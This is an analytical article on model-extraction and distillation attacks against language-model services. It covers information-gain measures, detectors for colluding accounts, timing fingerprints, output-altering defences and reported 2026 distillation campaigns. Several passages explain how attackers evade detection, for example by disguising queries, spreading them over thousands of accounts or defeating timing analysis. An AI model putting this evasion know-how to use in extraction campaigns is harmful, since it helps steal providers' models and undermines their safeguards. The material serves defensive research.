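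The operator could avoid double counting by treating all the accounts as a single user and recording only what each answer adds. The total for the lender's cut-off would then never exceed 10 bits, but it would still rise without any attack. If 100 honest customers each ask about one random applicant, their pooled answers contain the same 6 bits that the bank gained alone. A popular service eventually reveals most of its model to its customers as a group. The greedy search for colluding accounts by Kesarwani and colleagues has the same limitation.

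The inequality holds on average, so particular answers can violate it. If one account learns that the cut-off is in the upper half of the range, and another learns that it is no higher than the lowest value in that half, each has gained about 1 bit. Together they know the cut-off exactly and have all 10 bits.

Coordinated accounts can also make the sum of expected gains too low. If one account has narrowed the cut-off to the two lowest values, a second account can find out which it is with one query. The group gains 1 bit, but an operator who looks only at the second account's history expects a gain of 0.011 bits. This is the same mistake as with the attacker who had information from a former employee, except that here the information comes from another account. Recording the gain after seeing the answer corrects the underestimate on average, because the operator would record either 10 bits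 or about 0.001 bits with equal probability, for an average of about 5 bits.

Adding up the gains from individual answers still gives an upper limit on the total gain when the answers are noisy, as long as the system draws new noise for every answer. If answers share noise, the total can exceed the sum. Suppose a system tosses one coin to decide whether to give two yes-or-no answers truthfully or reverse them both. Neither answer reveals anything by itself, but together they show whether the two true answers are the same. The sum may therefore not be a safe upper limit for an operator who reuses noise to stop attackers from averaging it away.

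### Honest users also act alike

An operator can look for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way, instead of adding up what accounts learn. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested how well this search works when an operator can't link accounts through payments, devices or networks.

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The development data contained about a million user messages over 56 weeks, from 98,331 disguised internet addresses, each counted as one account. Khilar then finalized the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks of data. The simulated attackers controlled 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each of these accounts sent as many queries as a typical honest account, so none stood out by volume.

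The most robust detector works in the following steps:

1. It converts each query into a list of numbers and combines an account's queries into a profile, which shows how its topics differ from the previous four weeks' traffic.
2. It subtracts the average profile for the week, which removes topics that everyone has started asking about.
3. It calculates the similarity between every pair of accounts, (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| |y_b|), where y_a and y_b are the two profiles. This depends on the direction in which each account differs from normal, not on how far.
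4. It finds the group of accounts whose profiles point most strongly in the same direction.
5. It scores the group according to how concentrated its queries are on a broad topic, compared with how many are near-duplicates.
6. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold based on the highest-scoring groups in earlier weeks.

The threshold has to allow for honest users whose queries resemble each other. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send similar questions from several accounts. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. A campaign can be caught only if it looks more unusual than any honest group.

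Khilar also proved a limit that applies to any such test. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, a group of honest users happens to behave exactly like the attackers, independently of everyone else. If the operator allows false alarms in at most a share α of honest weeks, then

detection rate ≤ α / π

The detector receives the same input whether the group is honest or attacking, so it raises alarms equally often for both. If it often caught attackers, it would exceed the allowed false-alarm rate. For example, if such an honest group appears in one week out of five and the operator allows false alarms in 1% of weeks, no test can catch more than 5% of attack campaigns.

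Information gain cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest group that sends the same queries, because both receive the same answers and learn the same amount. Detection depends on how much an attacker's queries differ from honest ones, which is separate from how much they reveal about the model. An attacker who forwards real customers' questions could learn a great deal while looking exactly like those customers.

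If there is even a small consistent difference, an operator can accumulate evidence over time. With independent weekly scores, the number of weeks needed is roughly

ln(1/α) / D

where D measures how much a week's score with the campaign differs in distribution from one without it. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, this is about nine weeks. The attacker can keep learning throughout.

### How well did the group detectors work?

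The simple campaigns sent questions from a public mathematics dataset. On the 17 later weeks of data, Khilar's three main detectors caught these campaigns in 86%, 97% and 100% of weeks. Their false-alarm rates were just under 2%, about twice what Khilar intended. In the earlier data, detectors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost nothing.

Disguised campaigns were harder to detect. When the attackers mixed in ordinary questions, only one of the three detectors still caught them, and it did so in at least half of the weeks. Khilar also fine-tuned a small language model on the answers from each kind of campaign. Answers from the campaigns that evaded every detector improved its score on school mathematics problems by at most 42% as much as answers from an undisguised campaign did. This suggests that disguise can make the answers less useful for training, but the result comes from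 a single small model. Models that could already solve such problems needed only a few examples, and disguise did not measurably reduce their gains.

The attackers were unrealistically easy to find in one respect, because they made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. In larger populations where they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near 1%. With 50 attackers among 10,000 accounts, one detector caught none of them, even with an ideal threshold. The attackers' group would still have scored high enough to trigger an alarm, but the detector could no longer pick it out from the other groups. Attackers were even rarer in the base-rate example above, at 0.05% of accounts.

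The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. One test on the earlier data produced no false alarms in 960 windows, but the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week have much in common. Khilar therefore concludes only that the true rate is probably below 12%. If the windows had been independent, the result would have suggested a rate below 0.3%. The 0.3% false-alarm rate that Liu and colleagues report calls for the same caution, because they drew many overlapping windows from the same collections of queries.

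### Topic shift or extraction?

Khilar concludes that the detectors detect a coordinated change of topic, not extraction. One experiment simulated honest customers who used three or ten accounts to test the model on a standard set of school mathematics problems. One of the detectors raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it did for attackers. A company testing the service before buying it could look the same as a competitor copying it.

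The topic also determined which attacks the detector caught. On the earlier data, it caught campaigns of human-written mathematics questions in 94% of weeks and campaigns of computer-generated ones in 79%. It caught campaigns of broadly mixed instructions in only 1% of weeks, even though an attacker could use the answers to train a general-purpose copy of the model.

Information gain would not necessarily fix this, because the customer and the competitor gain the same information if they send the same mathematics problems. It might help with the broad campaigns, whose answers could be informative even though their topics are ordinary. But an operator would still need to find out which accounts belonged together before calculating what they had learned.

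### Using timing to link accounts

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) addresses that problem by looking at when requests start and finish instead of at their content. Attackers with many accounts usually have software that decides which account sends each request. If eight programs share 40 accounts, at most eight requests are in progress at any time, and when one account stops sending requests, another soon starts.

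One measure of this is the ratio

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account

Independent accounts have an R of about 1. When accounts take turns, the rises and falls in their activity partly cancel, so the total varies less and R falls below 1. If they all become busy at the same moments, R rises above 1. Other measures test for particular patterns, such as accounts being used in a fixed order by software.

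Timing works best after another detector has identified some of the attackers' accounts. In Khilar's earlier study, a content-based alarm typically flagged only 12–31% of the colluding accounts, but at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were colluding. Given 20% of a group's accounts, the timing method ranked the rest within 20 minutes. The probability that it ranked a member of the group above an account outside it was between 0.92 and 1.00, depending on the software. The tests included a live system with 742 accounts and records from a commercial service with up to 3,069.

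Even this accuracy leaves a base-rate problem. At a probability of 0.92, 8% of the other accounts, or about 240 out of 3,000, rank above the average member of the group. At 0.99, about 30 do. An operator could use such a list to decide whom to investigate first, but not to ban everyone near the top. Attackers can also organise their accounts so that timing is no help in detecting them, although in some of Khilar's tests they lost much of their speed by doing so.

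An operator who had linked a group of accounts could calculate their pooled information gain without searching every combination of accounts or adding up the gains of unrelated customers. Nobody appears to have tested this. The pooled gain would measure how much the group had learned, but not whether the group was honest. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and its timing looked just like an attacker's.

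## Can the measure be applied to large language models?

A large language model returns whole paragraphs instead of a label, and it has far too many parameters for an operator to track what a user knows about each one. The attacker's goal is different too. Someone who distils a language model usually wants a new model that can write code or solve maths problems about as well as the original, even if its parameters and phrasing differ.

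The percentage of the model extracted would therefore mean little. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange revealed 500 bits, the total would be 8 billion bits. A model with a trillion parameters of ten bits each would contain 10 trillion bits. On these illustrative figures, the distillers obtained less than 0.1% of the model, but that could still be enough to teach their own models valuable skills.

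*Beyond Labeling Oracles* similarly argues that an attacker who already has realistic data mainly uses a target classifier to label it, and that the answers reveal little else about the model's boundary between classes. People who distill language models also bring their own questions and want good answers. An operator would need to estimate how much another model could learn from those answers.

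### Surprise to a student model

In distillation, the original model is called the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student. An operator could use a weaker language model as a stand-in for the attacker's student. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The operator would run the student on the teacher's answer and add up how improbable each token was:

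surprise = −Σ log₂ p_student(token, given the question and the earlier tokens)

A token to which the student gave a probability of 1 adds nothing. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits. This applies the earlier idea of predictive entropy to text, but it is calculated for the answer the user received instead of averaged over possible answers.

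The trouble is that much of the surprise comes from wording. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and the teacher replies "Sure! The product is 408." The teacher picks at random from four greetings and eight ways of introducing the number, and the student knows this. But the student is bad at multiplication and gives 408 only a 50% chance. Treating each part of the reply as one token, the calculation is:

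| Part of the answer | Student's probability | Surprise to student | Teacher's probability | Surprise to teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure!" | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0 |
| "The product is" | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0 |
| "408" | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Total | | 6 bits | | 5 bits | 1 bit |

Five of the six bits are useless for learning multiplication. If the user asked the same question 100 times and the student learned the product from the first reply, the total would reach 501 bits.

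The operator can remove the random wording by subtracting the teacher's own surprise, as in the last column:

gain = Σ log₂( p_teacher / p_student )

After 100 repeats this total would still be 1 bit. BALD makes the same kind of correction. If the student's probabilities matched the user's beliefs, the average of this quantity over all possible teachers and answers would equal the mutual information between the model and the answer.

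The measure would still include information that has nothing to do with the skill. If the teacher always began with "Certainly!" and the student considered the four greetings equally likely, that word would add 2 bits. Those bits are information about the teacher, but they don't help anyone multiply. An operator who retrained the student after every answer would count the habit only once or twice, but retraining a student for each user would be expensive. With a fixed student, the habit would add 2 bits to every answer.

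A short answer can also be more useful than a long one that carries more bits. According to Anthropic, one of the three campaigns used Claude to grade other answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training a new model. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. A long film review could carry hundreds, but a developer training a model to write code would probably find the grade more useful.

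The choice of student also brings back the problem of the attacker's prior knowledge. A small student might assign a key step in a proof a probability of 1/64, which counts as 6 bits, while a strong student might assign it 1/2, which counts as 1 bit. An operator who used the small student would overestimate what a well-equipped laboratory learned from that step.

### Limiting what helps a student learn

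*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to limit distillation instead of detecting it. It deals with interfaces that return logits, the scores used to choose each token, which can reveal much more than text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most 16.6 bits, but 100,000 logits of 16 bits each could carry up to 1.6 million.

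Fang and colleagues measure the useful information in the logits as

I(X; Z | Y)

where X is the text so far, Y is the correct next token and Z is the list of logits. This is the mutual information between the text and the logits for someone who already knows the correct token. If the logits identified only that token, the measure would be zero, and a student would learn no more from them than from the correct answers.

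This measure is a stand-in for how useful the logits are as training material. It differs from the attacker's information gain because the attacker can already see the text so far. Fang and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate directly for a language model, so they use a surrogate student. They calculate the student's gradient, which here means the direction in which training on the logits would change its parameters. They then train a matrix to alter the logits so that the correct token stays likely but the gradient turns away from its original direction. In one experiment, the gradient turned by about 102 degrees, so training on the altered logits moved the student slightly against the original direction.

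The table shows the accuracy of student models from the Qwen2.5 family after standard distillation from a model with 7 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Test | Student's parameters | Trained on correct answers only | With original logits | With altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 billion | 68.4% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
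| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 58.8% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| MATH-500 | 3 billion | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| MMLU | 3 billion | 59.9% | 60.5% | 58.9% |

With a different distillation method, the 1.5-billion-parameter student's GSM8K score fell further, from 62.9% to 51.0%. The defence also made the teacher less accurate for honest users, lowering its MATH-500 score from 53.8% to 50.4%.

These results are weaker evidence for the information measure than they may appear. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix can't increase I(X; Z | Y). But an invertible matrix leaves it unchanged, and almost every matrix of the kind they train is invertible. The students probably did worse because the altered logits misled them, not because information was lost. An attacker who worked out the matrix could recover the original logits, and one who ignored the logits would get the score in the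 "correct answers only" column.

The gradients suggest a better way to score an answer. For a small training step of size s, the fall in a student's error on a set of test problems is approximately

s × (gradient from the answer · gradient from the test problems)

The dot product is large when training on the answer would change the student's weights in the same direction as training on the test problems. A random greeting should add little on average, because learning it doesn't make the student better at maths. An operator could choose test problems for the skills it most wants to protect, such as coding. But the estimate holds only for one small training step, so it would need updating as the student learned.

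The most direct method is to train a student model on everything an account has received and then test it, as the monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues does with decision trees. This would measure the skill itself, but training even a small language model for every account would take much more computation than building a decision tree.

### Which outputs teach a student most?

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) ran this kind of test on nine defences that change or shorten a model's answers. A 14-billion-parameter teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 about maths, 3,000 about code and 4,000 about other tasks. Jiang applied each defence to the same answers, trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the result, and tested the student on maths, code and conversation.

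Only one defence made a large difference. When Jiang removed the worked steps and left just the final answer, the student scored 31.4% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% with the steps included. Its coding score didn't fall, presumably because a program already contains most of the reasoning needed to write it. In the other 26 combinations of defence and test, the student kept at least 93% of its original score.

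The defences that failed show that the amount of text is a poor measure of its value to a student. Cutting answers off at 512 tokens, when the teacher could write up to 4,096, barely affected the scores. When another model rewrote the answers as freely as possible, the student scored 69.4% on maths, slightly more than before, so the exact wording seems to have mattered very little. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but had almost no effect on maths or code.

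The fall to 31.4% may overstate how much information the worked steps contained. The student was already a capable model before this training, and training it on bare answers may have taught it to stop showing its work, which would make it worse at hard problems even if it had lost no knowledge. Jiang also tested only a simple attacker and a student from the same family of models as the teacher.

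In related work, OpenAI studied how much more a student model learns from a teacher model's exact internal reasoning than from what users can see. Each training run began with the same student. In one version, the student learned from final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools, and in the other it had the teacher's exact reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the teacher's work came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks.

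After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually performed better. The students then had further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OKdiario, the student with the exact reasoning then stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other student did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reports that the advantage persisted at higher budgets.

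So a student can learn more from exact reasoning than from the visible output, but how much more depends on what the attacker does next, which a score calculated when the model answers can't take into account. Jiang's maths result is stronger evidence that students can learn far more from some outputs than from others. It also fits Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that other kinds of attack need far fewer queries when a model shows its reasoning.

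### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges it described in February to three Chinese companies. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

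The accounts often came through services that resell access to Claude. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They describe operators who spread requests over several providers, switch routes when one is blocked, and check the quality of the answers for signs of a defence.

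OpenAI found a campaign in which each account did very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July 2026 and describes the aim as extracting reasoning that the company withholds from users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI later found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July. The company attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot AI, but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the accounts.

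The 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, or about four each. If every answer revealed 500 bits, an average account would have gained only 2,000 bits from these requests over the two days. An honest programmer could exceed that in a morning. A limit on each account's information gain would not have caught this campaign unless the operator had already linked the accounts.

### What do providers say about detection?

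No provider appears to have said it uses an information-gain measure. In February Anthropic listed classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools for finding coordinated accounts among its detection methods. It described three typical signs of distillation: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training. The third is closest to information gain, but Anthropic doesn't describe measuring that value. Its example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

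The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They suggest comparing customers' usage with what is normal for their subscriptions, and watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. They also advise companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Jiang's experiments suggest that crude alterations would achieve little. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) present a more careful method, which rewrites a model's reasoning to make it less useful for training while keeping the answers correct.

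By October, Anthropic was concentrating on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans and usage caps for persistent offenders. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic sometimes banned accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, but that it doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques.

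The reported reduction is in the quantity of data, not necessarily in how much a student could learn from it. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Tokens are easier to count than information, and if they are all about equally useful, a drop in tokens means a similar drop in information. But Jiang's coding results suggest that distillers can still learn from ordinary answers. The estimate also presumably leaves out any distillers Anthropic hasn't noticed.

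OpenAI combines classifiers, API restrictions, training that makes models resist extraction, and investigations of coordinated accounts. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable reports that the success rate for recovering reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. It also reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

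Neither company explains in these statements what its classifiers calculate. Either company's classifiers might include an estimate of how useful an answer would be to a student model, or they might recognise only familiar wording and behaviour. Both companies have good reason to keep such details secret, since distillers would use them to avoid detection.

### Where could a per-answer estimate help?

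An estimate of how much each answer would teach a student model could be useful even if it can't identify attackers. Its most promising use is probably in deciding what to return. A provider could train student models on samples of its own outputs, find which parts teach them most, and withhold those parts or offer them only to verified customers. It could do this once for each type of output, which would avoid any calculation while a customer waits. Jiang's results suggest that this would protect maths more than code. They also show a drawback to withholding worked steps, which is that someone learning algebra wants the same steps as a distiller.

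A provider could also charge more for answers that teach a student model more, as Kesarwani and colleagues suggested in 2017. But the answers a weak model couldn't have predicted are often the ones honest customers most need, so those customers would pay extra for asking hard questions.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* gives an example of how hard it would be to set a price that deterred copying. Labelling a dataset of 60,000 small photographs by hand would cost about $2,400. An attacker who needed 20 million artificial queries to copy a model trained on that data would lose money if each query cost more than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 realistic photographs could pay up to $0.80 per query. That is 20 times the $0.04 per image that the paper gives for Amazon's labelling service, so a price high enough to stop this attacker would also drive away honest customers.

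Anthropic already uses prices as a deterrent in a different way. Clubic reports that since 24 September 2026 the company has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, even when Claude produces no answer. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, but honest customers may also have to pay when their requests are wrongly blocked. If informative answers were priced higher instead, customers would at least get an answer for their money.

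An estimate could also help reviewers decide which accounts to examine first. Suppose timing or payment details have linked two groups of 50 accounts, and both groups send many similar prompts. If the answers sent to the first group would barely improve a student model, while those sent to the second would make it much better at coding, a reviewer should start with the second. That group might belong to a software company, so a high score would be a reason to investigate it, but not to ban it.

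If thousands of prompts produced nearly the same answer, the later prompts should add almost nothing to the estimate, while a detector based on repetition would give them a higher score. Distillers who reuse the same prompt with new data each time would score highly on both measures.
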